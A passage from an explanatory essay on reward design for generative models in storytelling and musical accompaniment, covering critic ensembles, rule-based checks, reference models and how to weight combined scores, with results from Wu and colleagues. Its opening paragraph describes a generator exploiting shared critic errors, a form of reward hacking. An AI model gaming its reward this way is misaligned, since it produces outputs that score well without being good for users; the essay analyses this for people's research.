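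Averaging can't remove a mistake that every critic makes. If all five wrongly give a galactic story a 9, their agreement makes the score look reliable. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that critics' scores tend to differ for outputs near the border between good and bad examples in their training data, but can share the same error for outputs far from anything in that data. Training pushes the generator toward these distant outputs. Using several critics therefore slows exploitation but doesn't end it, as is also true of hiding rubric criteria at random.

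*UMM-RM* (2025) reviews later methods that reduce the computation needed for groups of critics by letting them share most of a network or by averaging their parameters into one critic. Critics that share more of a network may also share more mistakes. For stories, training critics on judgements from different groups of readers may help more. But a cautious score would then penalise stories that divide those groups, including some that one group loves.

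### Dividing the work, and who sets the balance

As a rough guide, these cases support using rules for requirements that people can state, such as a word limit or the format of a chord sequence, and critics for qualities that people can recognise but not easily describe, such as whether chords go well with a melody. The reference model covers requirements that nobody thought to specify, such as ordinary grammar. It may not preserve variety, though. In the live accompanist it didn't, but a discriminator trained on human songs largely did.

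Somebody still has to choose how much each part of a combined score counts, and no ground truth exists for that either. Wu and colleagues gave the coherence critics, the rules and the discriminator equal weight. On the new collection of songs, ReaLchords had slightly better harmony than their system (0.475 against 0.470) but less variety (8.4 against 11.3). Neither figure shows how much added variety would justify a small loss of harmony. RLMR avoids fixed weights by putting requirements before quality, but somebody has to choose that order too.

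The objection is right, although some of these choices matter less than others. When Wu and colleagues doubled the weight of the coherence critics, harmony and variety barely changed. Doubling the discriminator's weight lowered harmony from 0.497 to 0.456 and slightly reduced variety. A designer could run similar tests, then play the intended listeners the versions that differ most. Improvising musicians may want more adventurous accompaniment, while a café owner may be happy with a few repeated chords.
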